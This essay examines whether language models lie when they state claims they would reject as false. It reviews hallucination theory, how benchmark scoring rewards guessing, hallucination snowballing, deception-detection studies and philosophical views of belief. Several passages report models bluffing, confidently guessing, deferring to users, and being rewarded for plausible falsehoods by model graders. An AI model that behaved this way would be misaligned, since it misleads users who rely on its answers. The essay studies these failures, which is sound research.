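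These results have limits as an explanation of self-rejected claims. In the control questions for the open models, the false claims paired an invented cure with a real disease such as malaria. Rejecting these is probably easier than rejecting a wrong cure the model has just produced itself. Some verdicts may also come from reasoning about the test instead of from memory. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was shown lottery numbers from two decades earlier, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably a fabricated test. Davidson and colleagues also cite earlier work by Yuda Song and others, who found no gap in Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions. They think those facts were common enough for the models to have learned to produce as well as verify them.

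### When true and false claims look alike

For many facts, a model hasn't even partly learned the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that such errors follow from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that generating valid text is at least as hard as classifying text as valid or invalid. A model assigns a probability to every piece of text, so anyone can turn it into a classifier by counting a text as valid when its probability is above some threshold. If this classifier often confuses true claims with false ones, the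 model must also generate false claims fairly often.

To state the result, divide all plausible texts into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors, and write $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ for the number of texts in each. The training text comes from a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, and the model has learned an approximation of it, $\hat{p}$. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability that $\hat{p}$ gives to texts in $\mathcal{E}$. The classifier accepts a text when $\hat{p}$ gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Its own error rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "Is-It-Valid"), comes from a test in which half the items are valid texts drawn from $p$ and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Then

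$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts the classifier accepts and the total probability $p$ gives to them.

In an invented example, ten people each have one true birthday and 364 false ones, so there are 10 valid claims and 3,640 errors. The distribution $p$ mentions all ten people equally often, but the model has learned only six of the birthdays. It gives each of those six true claims probability 1/10. For each of the other four people, it spreads 1/10 evenly over the 365 possible dates, so every claim about them has probability 1/3,650.

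- The model speaks about the four unknown people 40% of the time and then almost always names a wrong date, so $\text{err} = 0.4 \times 364/365 \approx 0.399$.
- The classifier's threshold is 1/3,640. It accepts the six known birthdays and rejects everything else, including four true claims. It is therefore wrong on four tenths of the valid half of the test and never wrong on the other half, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 0.2$.
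- Both the model and $p$ give the six accepted claims a total probability of 0.6, so $\delta = 0$.

The right-hand side is then $0.4 - 10/3{,}640 \approx 0.397$, just below the actual error rate of 0.399.

The model in this example could avoid all its errors by saying "I don't know" about everyone, but it would then no longer match its training text, and $\delta$ would be large. Kalai and colleagues show that the standard pretraining objective pushes $\delta$ towards zero, so they expect errors from a model fresh out of pretraining. They don't think errors are unavoidable in a finished product. Their rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern is that if, for example, 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

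The classifier in the proof compares the model's probability for a claim with a threshold. Nobody asks the model whether the claim is true, so the result is not a theorem about the generation-verification gap. The inequality also gives only a lower limit on errors. Suppose that for all ten people, the model split its probability evenly between the true birthday and one particular wrong date. It would be wrong half the time. Yet the classifier would score almost perfectly, because it would correctly reject all but ten of the 3,640 false claims, and the lower limit would be zero. The ten false claims it accepted would be the ones the model makes, so a model can be good at rejecting false claims in general and still be bad at rejecting its own.

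The theory explains false statements without appealing to belief or intention. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counts anything in the distribution of training documents as a fact, whether or not it is true. A process that only fitted text would make these errors too.

The theory can also explain some rejections. A verifier can reasonably reject "3 July" without knowing a better answer, and a model that never knew the right date has not concealed it.

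### Credit for guessing

A lack of knowledge doesn't explain why a model names a date instead of admitting it doesn't know. In the lottery test, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to give winning numbers for many early draws, while the smaller Gemini models never declined and gave wrong numbers. Kalai and colleagues blame much of this guessing on how developers score models.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can answer 70 correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 30, it scores 70. If it guesses on all 30 with a one-in-five chance each time, it will on average score 76 but make 24 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine use the scoring described above. The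 tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains some hallucinations.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. Answering then beats declining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > t.$$

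With $t = 0.75$, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). The model that guessed on 30 questions would then lose 72 points for its 24 errors and finish with 4, while the one that abstained would still score 70.

The usual scoring also rewards a model for stating its best guess and then rejecting it. On an open question, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer. If the model is then asked whether that guess is true, and gets one point for a correct verdict, its best reply is "no" whenever the guess is more likely false than true. A model that maximised its score on both questions would therefore reject every best guess with a probability below one half.

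Such a contradiction is poor evidence of a lie, since the model has only failed to label its guess as a guess. That omission can still mislead, because a user who hears "15 June" will assume the model has some basis for it. Kalai and colleagues compare it to students bluffing in written exams, which suggests something worse than guessing, because a student who bluffs wants the examiner to think he knows the answer. When a computer checks answers against a key, a model gains nothing by seeming knowledgeable, because only correct answers earn points. Several of the ten benchmarks, however, use another language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders may sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct. Training against such a grader would reward falsehoods for being plausible. The result would be close to what Evans and colleagues call an AI lie, which requires that a statement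 be selected for the speaker's benefit but requires no belief on the speaker's part.

The arithmetic shows that the scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of models' actual guessing results from it. Kalai and colleagues didn't train matching models under the two scoring rules and compare them. They do cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they prefer. That is consistent with their account, though reinforcement learning changes many other things about a model. Even if developers don't train directly on benchmarks, choosing which version of a model to release by its benchmark scores will tend to favour versions that guess.

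### Committing to an answer too early

In the cases so far, the model lacked an answer or was unable to produce it. In other cases, it could easily have worked out that its claim was false. In a well-known example from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 said that it doesn't.

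Zhang and colleagues thought the order of the reply was the cause. People usually say yes or no before they explain, and models trained on human text do the same. In this study, GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98% of the time. But a model does a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, and theoretical work suggests that this isn't enough to test whether a large number is prime. The first word is therefore often a guess. Once the model has written "No", a factorisation is the most natural continuation, so the model gives one even though the number is prime. Zhang and colleagues called this effect hallucination snowballing.

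They tested it on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, using greedy decoding:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, where the answer was always yes;
- whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, where the answer was always no;
- whether a traveller could get from one city to another on a list of 12 one-way flights, where the answer was again always no.

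To support a wrong answer to any of these questions, the model has to make a specific false claim about a number's factors, a senator's education or which flights are on the list. The researchers extracted that claim and asked the same model about it in a new session.

| Task | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: supporting claim rejected | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: supporting claim rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
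| Prime numbers | 75% | 93% | 68% | 37% |
| Senators | 87% | 74% | 31% | about two thirds |
| Flights | 88% | 94% | 82% | 97% |

Averaged over the tasks, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false supporting claims and ChatGPT 67%, whereas Gemma 3 27B rejected only about a third of wrong trivia answers. The difference is less surprising given that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had to do things like divide by 13 or look for a flight on a list. These tasks take a short procedure and little stored knowledge, so a model that runs the right small check can usually get it right.

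The experiment has two weaknesses as a measure of what the models knew. The researchers asked about the supporting claim, not the original answer, so a model that rejected 13 as a factor might still have maintained that 9677 was not prime. Also, every number in the first task was prime, so no factor a model proposed could be right. A model that answered "no" to every question about divisibility would have scored perfectly. ChatGPT didn't do this, since it caught only 37% of its false factors, but a tendency to answer "no" may explain part of GPT-4's 93%.

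Snowballing looks more like lying than the other causes do. The model makes a false claim that supports its earlier mistake, though it can reject that claim with one simple check. A person who did this would seem to be covering up. But when Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, so that the models reasoned before answering, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83% to 4% and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%. If the models had been trying to pass off primes as composite numbers, they could have used the extra steps to invent factors. Their errors seem to have come from answering before they had worked through the problem.

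The instruction didn't stop snowballing altogether. GPT-4 still got 58 of the 1,500 questions wrong, and for 55 of them it identified a false supporting claim as false when asked about it separately. A wrong step early in the reasoning could have the same effect as a hasty "No" had before. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the mechanism as association, in which earlier text, including a false premise or a repeated wrong answer, strengthens the model's link to a false continuation.

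### Later evidence on early commitment

That experiment used GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the leading models of 2023, and is now mainly of historical interest. In a conference version under the same title, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added Meta's Llama 2 70B, which recognised 94% of its false supporting claims. They also wrote harder questions that combined three problems, such as which of three states had ever had a senator from a given university. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 went wrong on these more than half the time, even when told to think step by step. A March 2024 rerun of the original experiments supported the earlier conclusions.

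Later researchers have mostly studied related effects without showing models their own false justifications. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), whose subtitle states that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models, uses a stronger outside model to judge errors. This method can show that an early mistake persists, but not that the original model could have recognised the mistake.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) looks for early commitment in the probabilities of 18 models, from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In instruction-tuned models, between 16% and 47% of hallucinations occurred even though the model gave the correct answer a substantial probability when it committed to an answer. The share was higher in larger models. By the second piece of text, the largest models had almost no uncertainty about how to continue, whether or not they had started correctly.

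The subtitle of that work says that larger models misfire "despite knowing the answer", which is too strong. The work counts a probability of 0.2 as substantial, but a model can give the right answer a probability of 0.2 while giving a wrong one 0.6. If it then chooses the wrong one, it is following its best estimate. The finding does show that a model can begin a wrong answer while the right one is still a real possibility, and then continue as if there had been no alternative. A rising share of such hallucinations also doesn't mean that larger models hallucinate more, since they may make fewer errors of other kinds.

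Many current models reason at length before answering, which should prevent a hasty "Yes" or "No", but false steps in the reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) gave models puzzles about colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The models sometimes claimed connections that weren't in the puzzle. In one version of the task, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly called a puzzle impossible 39 times, and in 33 of those cases the puzzle would have been impossible if the invented connections had existed. In many other responses, the models seemed to notice an invented connection and correct it before answering. Neither result shows whether a model would have rejected the uncorrected connections if asked about them separately.

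A different failure is harder to explain by early commitment. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports a model that was asked to name the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, a 1920s jazz band. Its reasoning settled, with some doubt, on Freddie Keppard, but its final answer was Fred Hager. Both were wrong, since the band's leader was Jelly Roll Morton. But the model still stated something other than the conclusion it had just written down, and no earlier commitment to Hager accounts for the switch. A person who did this might have changed their mind, slipped or meant to mislead, and the transcript alone doesn't show which of these the model's behaviour most resembles.

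## Which shows what the model believes, its answer or its verdict on that answer?

The standard account of lying depends on what the speaker believes, so to apply it to the Suez answer we have to decide whether the model believed the canal opened in 1859. An experimenter can test this with a single question, by asking when the canal opened and treating the answer as the belief, or by asking whether the claim "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" is true and treating the verdict as the belief. The two methods always disagree for a self-rejected claim.

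Treating either the answer or the verdict as a sign of belief has some basis in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) includes, among the things people typically do when they believe something, asserting it when conditions favour sincerity, which a model appears to do when it answers. It also includes assenting when someone else puts the claim to them, provided they understand it and want to reveal their opinion, which resembles a verdict. Gilbert Ryle similarly wrote, in a passage that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel quotes in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, that people who believe the ice is dangerously thin tell others so without hesitation and agree when others say it. The concept of belief doesn't settle which counts for more when a speaker does one without the other.

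### Reasons to trust the verdict

The main reason to favour the verdict is accuracy. As the basketball scores showed, a model can often recognise a fact it can't reliably produce. Davidson and colleagues compare this to human memory, in which some psychologists think recall and recognition rely on partly different processes. If a model has stored 1869 but only the verification question brings it out, the verdict is better evidence of what it has stored.

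But a question that gets more accurate replies about canals doesn't necessarily better reveal what the model believes. Beliefs can be false, and a question can improve a reply by supplying a clue. A verification question always gives the model extra information, because it includes a candidate answer. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject "Banana" as the French capital far more easily than "London". It could reject "Banana" knowing only that capitals are cities. The extra accuracy therefore supports using the verdict as evidence of belief only if it comes from what the model already knew about the subject.

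A verdict also has the advantage of judging the claim whose honesty is in doubt, whereas an answer may be only a best guess that the model would judge probably wrong.

Finally, a verifier can reject a claim without offering a replacement, so it is under less pressure to invent one. But a yes-or-no question can create pressure to give a verdict. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, declined most open questions about facts with little coverage in the training data, but didn't decline in the same way when asked to verify claims.

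### Partial information and a lean towards yes

A model can reject 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened without knowing that the right year is 1869. It may have learned only that the canal opened after the American Civil War, which ended in 1865. That would be enough for a charge of lying, since liars have to believe that what they say is false but needn't know the truth. It would not show that the model was holding back the right date.

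Partial information makes a verdict a worse guide to what the model believes when that information is about the question rather than the canal. A model might say no because the date looks like a trick, much as Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected that some lottery numbers were part of a test. The verdict would then reflect the model's view of how people write tests.

Models may also lean towards yes or no regardless of the claim. Davidson and colleagues measure this as the difference between how often a model accepts true statements and how often it rejects false ones. The lean towards yes was stronger in smaller Gemini 3 models, which developers train to imitate a larger model, a process called distillation. Longer reasoning strengthened the lean in GPT-5.4 but weakened it in Gemini 3.

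When a model leans towards answering "yes", its "no" is stronger evidence than its "yes". GPT-5.4 accepted 82% of true statements and 36% of false ones with less reasoning, and 90% and 39% with more. A "yes" was therefore about 2.3 times as likely for a true statement as for a false one at both settings (82/36 and 90/39). A "no" was 3.6 times as likely for a false statement as for a true one with less reasoning (64/18), and about 6 times as likely with more (61/10). However, the false statements in these tests were not the model's own mistakes, and Gemma 3 27B was worse at detecting its own wrong answers than wrong answers from elsewhere.

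### Verdicts that change with the conversation

A verdict is poor evidence of belief if it changes whenever someone expresses doubt. Llama3-70b kept only a third of its commonsense answers after a user said they were probably wrong. Its beliefs about the facts can hardly have changed every time it dropped an answer. More likely, training had made it defer to users.

Training can also make a model stand by something false. In work from the summer of 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues trained question-answering models using the judgements of a second model, which they had deliberately made wrong about fruit. One of the trained models, a version of GPT-3.5, read a passage stating that apples are round, said that they were square, and when asked whether it was sure, replied that they were "definitely square". The researchers then gave it a conversation in which GPT-4 had already written the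 correct answer. When they asked whether it was sure, it apologised and withdrew that answer. They hadn't trained it to reaffirm or retract anything.

In these examples, the same faulty training seems to have shaped both the answer and the verdict, so their agreement is little evidence that the model believes what it said. They are single examples from an old model, but they weaken the assumption that a model believes an answer if it also judges that answer true.

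The wording of the request matters too. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) compares two ways of getting a model to identify lies. In one, the model classifies a response with a yes or a no. In the other, it gets a chance to confess, and GPT-5.2 judges whether its reply amounts to a confession. Performance varied with both the prompting strategy and the model, so the researchers chose the best set-up for each model before the final test. That is sensible for building a lie detector, but the variation means that different reasonable questions can produce different verdicts from the same model.

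A verdict can also depend on whether the model treats the text as its own. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees a question and two responses, one of which a monitor has flagged as deceptive. The model wrote both responses earlier but isn't told this, and it has to say which one it would produce. One of the two base models tested almost never chose the flagged response, giving it a probability of at most 0.08. The other, a Qwen model, also mostly chose the unflagged response, except on a set of disinformation tasks, where its choices were about at chance.

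In one sense the models were wrong, because they had written the responses they disowned. But those responses came from prompts meant to produce deception, and a model may have been predicting, perhaps correctly, what it would write without such a prompt. Either way, "Would you say this?" is a different question from "Is this true?", because a model could disown a claim just for sounding unlike its usual replies, whether or not it believes the claim.

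### Did the judgement exist before the question?

Asking a model for a verdict may create a judgement that it didn't have before. The philosopher Robert Audi drew the relevant distinction in "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994). A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds but isn't thinking about, such as the belief that their street has a name. A disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief when the matter comes up.

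Suppose a sales assistant tells a customer that a sofa will fit through his front door. She knows the sofa is 95 cm wide at its narrowest, and he has told her the door is 90 cm wide, but she hasn't compared the two numbers. If someone asked her whether a 95 cm sofa fits through a 90 cm door, she would immediately say no. She is disposed to believe that the sofa won't fit, but she doesn't believe it yet, so she is being careless with the customer, not lying to him.

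Byerly (2012), in *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition*, uses Audi's terms to describe a disposition to believe. Every disposition has "realization conditions", under which it shows itself, and "constitutive manifestations", which are the results. A fragile glass, for example, shatters under enough pressure. For a disposition to believe, the conditions are other mental states, such as an experience or a pair of beliefs, and the result is a new belief. Just as a fragile glass isn't already broken, the sales assistant doesn't already believe that the sofa won't fit.

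The model's rejection of 1859 could be of either kind. If it has stored the fact that the canal opened in 1869, the verdict reveals a belief it already had when it answered. But it may have stored only that digging began in 1859 and took ten years, and worked out the opening date when it saw the claim. Then nothing it believed while answering contradicted its answer, and the standard account of lying doesn't apply. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-4's false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677. GPT-4 could reject 13 as a factor when asked, but it may have done the necessary arithmetic only then.

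Even with people, it isn't always possible to separate what someone believes from what they could merely work out. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, without having stored each of these beliefs. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people implicitly believe whatever they can swiftly derive from what they have stored. But swiftness comes in degrees, so this doesn't give a sharp boundary. If "swiftly" is read generously, even the sales assistant believed that the sofa wouldn't fit.

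Speed is also a worse guide to whether a belief was already held for models than for people. When a model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning first, it does about the same amount of computation whether it is recalling a fact or combining two. When it reasons at length first, we can at least see that it had to work something out. The most careful verdicts may be more likely to be right, but they may also be the least useful for showing what the model believed earlier, because they are more likely to be new.

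### What can be said for the answer

We normally learn what people believe from what they sincerely tell us, and seldom ask a second question to check. Users treat a model's answers the same way. If someone puts 1859 in a school essay because the model gave that date, it doesn't help them that the model would have rejected it in a different conversation. Users' reliance on answers is a good reason to hold developers responsible for them, but it doesn't show that the model believed them, because people can rely just as much on a lie.

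A better argument is that an answer can draw on stored information that the speaker would hesitate to endorse. Philosophers discuss a nervous exam candidate who has learned that Elizabeth I died in 1603 but thinks she has forgotten. She writes 1603 as if guessing, and if asked, she would say she wasn't sure. Philosophers disagree about whether she believes the date, but her answer clearly reflects what she learned better than her doubts do. A model that answers 15 to "what is 7+8?" and then rejects 15 may be in a similar position.

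Even so, there are several reasons not to treat an answer as a belief. Random sampling can make a model give different answers to the same question. Greedy decoding stops this variation, but then the experimenter can't see when another answer was almost as likely. Rewording the question can also change the answer. In a small preliminary test in 2023, Hofstätter and colleagues asked models ten questions, each phrased in several ways. The original GPT-3 scored below 10% for consistency, although later versions trained to follow instructions reached 75%. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models passed their consistency checks more often, so this problem seems to shrink as models improve.

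An open question also pushes the model to answer, and the usual benchmark scoring rewards answering. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and there is little reason to think it believed any of them before writing them down. Audi's distinction therefore also weakens the answer as evidence of belief. An open question, like a verification question, can lead the model to form a new judgement, or the model can give a date without forming any judgement about it.

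A further problem is that a model may answer as a character. Experimenters can remove an assigned character by asking a neutral question, as Ren and colleagues do. The default character that developers give a model is harder to remove, particularly when the question is about the model itself. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect deception, includes two-choice questions about a model's own architecture and training. One asks whether the model's training accurately captures human priorities or might work against them. The study treats Gemma 27B's choice as honest and the other option as deceptive.

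The researchers say these labels are "not introspective ground truth". Gemma's choices matched the expected answers in the original question set 69% of the time, so using the expected answers instead would have swapped the honest and deceptive labels on 31% of the questions. If developers have trained a model to give a particular account of itself, its choice shows what it learned to say. Two-choice questions also fall between an answer and a verdict, because the model must choose something, as when answering, but can see the candidates, as when giving a verdict.

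### One model, three incompatible answers

In an invented example, an experimenter repeatedly asks a model what year a bridge opened, and the model gives different years. The experimenter then asks it separately about three of those years, at most one of which can be right.

| Year | How often the model gives it | Probability that the model judges it true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.2 |
| B | 30% | 0.9 |
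| C | 5% | 0.8 |
| All others | 20% | Not tested |

If we go by the most frequent answer, the model believes A. But it gives other years more than half the time, and when shown A, it answers no four times out of five. Going by a single sampled answer would make the model's belief depend on when we ask.

A stricter method is to ask three times and credit the model with a belief only if it gives the same year each time. The chance that all three answers match is about $0.45^3 + 0.30^3 \approx 0.12$, since the other years add almost nothing. The experimenter would therefore usually conclude that the model has no belief about the bridge. When the answers did match, they would be A about three times in four, and the experimenter would credit the model with believing an answer it nearly always rejects.

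If we go by verdicts instead, and say that the model believes whatever it accepts more than half the time, then it believes both B and C, which can't both be true. Davidson and colleagues' invented fact with two accepted answers is a milder case. For the friends who disagree about a basketball score, they calculate that GPT-5.4 would accept both versions 10% of the time and neither version 17.6% of the time. So in more than a quarter of such disputes, its verdicts wouldn't identify one score as its belief.

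Perhaps the numbers are degrees of belief, so that the model doesn't fully believe anything but is 90% confident of B. One standard approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, equates people's degree of belief in a claim with the most they would pay for a bet that returns 1 unit if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. On this reading, the model would pay 0.2 for a bet on A, 0.9 for B and 0.8 for C, or 1.9 in total. Since at most one bet can win, it would be certain to lose at least 0.9, so these can't be a reasonable bettor's degrees of belief.

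Choosing the year with the highest score avoids the contradiction and gives B. But B is only slightly ahead of C, and a different phrasing might reverse their order. The result also depends on which years the experimenter tests. Someone who tested only A and C would conclude that the model believes C. Someone who tested only A, because that was the model's answer, would learn that the model rejects A but not what it believes instead.

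Rodriguez and colleagues ask which answers a model should accept when it has spread its probability over several. They propose that its confidence in an answer as a verifier should rise and fall with its confidence as a generator. The bridge model fails this test because it prefers A when answering but B when judging. A model will often innocently reject its own best guess as more likely wrong than right, but that can't explain this case. If the model were really 90% confident of B, B would have been its best guess.

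If the verifier is biased towards yes, its high scores for B and C in the table may mean little, because it might accept many plausible years. Its low score for A goes against that bias, so the evidence that the model rejects A would be stronger than the evidence that it believes B. A charge of lying about A requires only evidence that the model rejects A, provided that the rejection reflects a judgement the model already had when it answered.

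### How the choice of method changes who is lying

The two methods can give opposite labels to the same statement. Suppose the bridge model states one of the three years in a press release. The table below compares the statement with the model's most frequent answer, A, and separately with its usual verdict on that year. "Dishonest" means only that the statement differs from the belief the method attributes to the model.

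| Year in the press release | Belief taken from the answer | Belief taken from the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Honest | Dishonest |
| B | Dishonest | Honest |
| C | Dishonest | Honest |

Researchers use both answers and verdicts to measure belief. Ren and colleagues use the model's answers. They ask a neutral question three times, and a judge model works out what each free-text reply implies about a fixed proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions as a check. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* instead has the model classify each statement as a lie or the truth. If the bridge model named B under pressure and Ren and colleagues had found that its settled answer was A, they would record a lie, but the model itself would usually classify the statement as true.

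Ren and colleagues also compare the two methods, although they present the comparison as a check on their benchmark. They took statements that GPT-4o had made under pressure and followed each with a new request meant to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its assigned role. If GPT-4o's reply began with "Answer: No", they counted it as admitting a lie. When evasive statements were left out, these self-reports agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time, so the two methods disagreed on about one statement in six.

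Not all of that disagreement comes from the difference between answers and verdicts. GPT-4o may sometimes have stayed in its role and defended the lie. The judge model also makes mistakes. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, drawn from all the models they tested, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. But the comparison also left out much of the disagreement that the bridge example describes, because it covered only statements that the benchmark had labelled honest or dishonest. The benchmark gives those labels only when the model's neutral answers are consistent, so a model whose neutral answers vary between A and B would mostly have been in the "no belief" group.

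The choice of method probably matters little for facts a model knows well, but for facts it has half learned, lie rates from the two methods can't be compared. A cautious researcher could use both and suspect a lie only when a statement conflicts with both the model's neutral answers and its verdict. A model meets this test if it names Toronto as the capital of France because a prompt told it to, but otherwise says Paris and rejects Toronto. The Suez answer doesn't meet it, because the model gave 1859 in reply to a neutral question. To call that answer a lie, we would need other evidence, such as which date the model uses in tasks that depend on when the canal opened.

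## Can a model that contradicts itself be said to have one belief?

If we take either the answer or the verdict as the model's belief, we assume that the model has a single view of when the Suez Canal opened. Some philosophers reject that assumption even for people, because they think a person can have a piece of information for one purpose and lack it for another. Others accept the idea of a single belief but look for it in a system's overall behaviour or internal states rather than in any one reply.

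### The word ending in "mt"

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) ask whether any English word ends in "mt". One does, "dreamt". Anyone who can spell "dreamt" already knows that it ends in "mt", and would agree at once if someone pointed it out, yet the puzzle takes some thought. They argue that people have this information available for spelling the word or checking a claim about it, but not for answering the question. Solving the puzzle makes it available for that purpose too.

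They compare this to a phone book. With the listings sorted by name, it takes seconds to find a person's number, but finding out whose number is 545-3899 could mean reading every page. Sorting the same listings by number would make the second task easy and the first one hard.

Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* gives an example even closer to a language model. When someone asks Lucille for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. When someone asks whether the name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Both questions require the same information, but no single degree of confidence in the name predicts both her hesitation and her immediate "yes". Unlike Lucille, who says she doesn't know, a model in her position often names someone.

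Elga and Rayo describe such people with an access table. Each row pairs a purpose with the information the person can use immediately for that purpose. The table below describes the Suez model in the same way, on the assumption that the model has stored the right date but doesn't retrieve it when asked the open question.

| Purpose | Information available to the model |
|---|---|
| Answering "When did the Suez Canal open?" | The canal has some connection with 1859 |
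| Judging "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" | The canal opened in 1869, so the claim is false |
| Judging "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" | The canal opened in 1869, so the claim is true |
| Working out the canal's age | Unknown until someone tests it |

Saying that the model believes both dates would leave out which one it gives as an answer, as Elga and Rayo's example of a confused witness shows. The witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless man. A second witness does the reverse. "Believes both" fits the two witnesses equally well, so we can't use it to predict which of them will pick out a bearded man. Similarly, it fits both a model that answers 1859 and rejects it and one that answers 1869 and rejects it, though only the first gives its users a false date.

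Egan adds that new information may reach some rows but not others. This would explain why Davidson and colleagues' retrained models gave the new answers but still accepted the old ones.

### Which row matters for lying?

On the standard account, liars believe that what they say is false. An access table makes this condition ambiguous. Let $p$ be the claim that the canal opened in 1859, and let $I(c)$ be the information available for purpose $c$. "The model believes that $p$ is false" could then mean:

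- $I(c)$ rules out $p$ for at least one purpose;
- $I(c)$ rules out $p$ for so many purposes that the model generally behaves as if $p$ were false;
- $I(c)$ rules out $p$ for the particular purpose of answering the user's question.

The "at least one purpose" reading has a precedent. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, attribute to Robert Stalnaker the rule that people believe whatever at least one fragment of their mind contains. By this rule, the Suez answer meets the condition, and so does any other claim that a model rejects because of stored information.

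But the rule would also count some honest people as liars. To turn right on a bicycle, riders typically start by steering left. Competent cyclists use this information whenever they turn, yet Elga and Rayo note that most of them say the opposite when they explain how to ride. A father who teaches his daughter to steer right to turn right is sincere, even though the information he uses to ride contradicts what he tells her. Elga and Rayo find Stalnaker's rule tempting but don't accept it.

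They prefer to say that a person holds a belief when that person's access table predicts enough of the behaviour we ordinarily associate with it. This is close to Anthropic's definition, under which a statement is a lie if the model generally believes otherwise. If the Suez model used 1869 in timelines, calculations and verdicts, we could reasonably say that it believed the canal opened in 1869. It still wouldn't follow that the model lied, because people who misspeak also generally have the right belief. Liars say something despite thinking it false, so that thought has to be available to them while they choose their words.

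Whether the answer is a lie depends on the row for answering the question in the table above. Nothing in that row rules out 1859, so the answer isn't a lie on the standard account. The verdict is good evidence of what information the model can use when checking an answer, but weak evidence of what it could use when giving one.

On this reading, it also matters less whether the verdict revealed an existing belief or created a new one. For Elga and Rayo, information is available if a person can use it at once, whether or not they had stored it in that form. They borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh: a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the seller keeps it in a warehouse or prints it on demand. The model may have stored the opening date, or worked it out when it saw the claim. Either way, it wasn't lying if it couldn't use the date to answer the open question.

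A model's answer alone doesn't show what was in the answering row of its access table. Elga and Rayo use access tables to predict behaviour only in combination with a person's desires. A model might answer 1859 because it has no date available and wants to help, or because it has 1869 available and wants to mislead.

### The risk of a row for every prompt

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that fragments only redescribe the behaviour they are supposed to explain. On the fragmentation view, a belief is "active" when it guides what someone does, so it is true by definition that people act on their active beliefs. Psychologists can discover what helps people recall a fact, such as recent use or a cue like the first letters of a name, but those discoveries explain the behaviour without any help from fragments.

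Norby also argues that fragments don't distinguish believing something from going along with it. Suppose someone refers to "the man with the gold tooth", and the listener knows the tooth isn't gold but doesn't correct them, to keep the conversation moving. During the conversation, the listener behaves as if the tooth were gold, which is all that having a belief in a fragment requires.

If Norby is right, we could use an access table to excuse any lie. Take the model that names Toronto as the capital of France because a user told it to answer incorrectly. We could add a row for "answering after an instruction to be wrong" and list Toronto as the capital there. The model's statement would then match the information in that row, and we would have to call the model honest.

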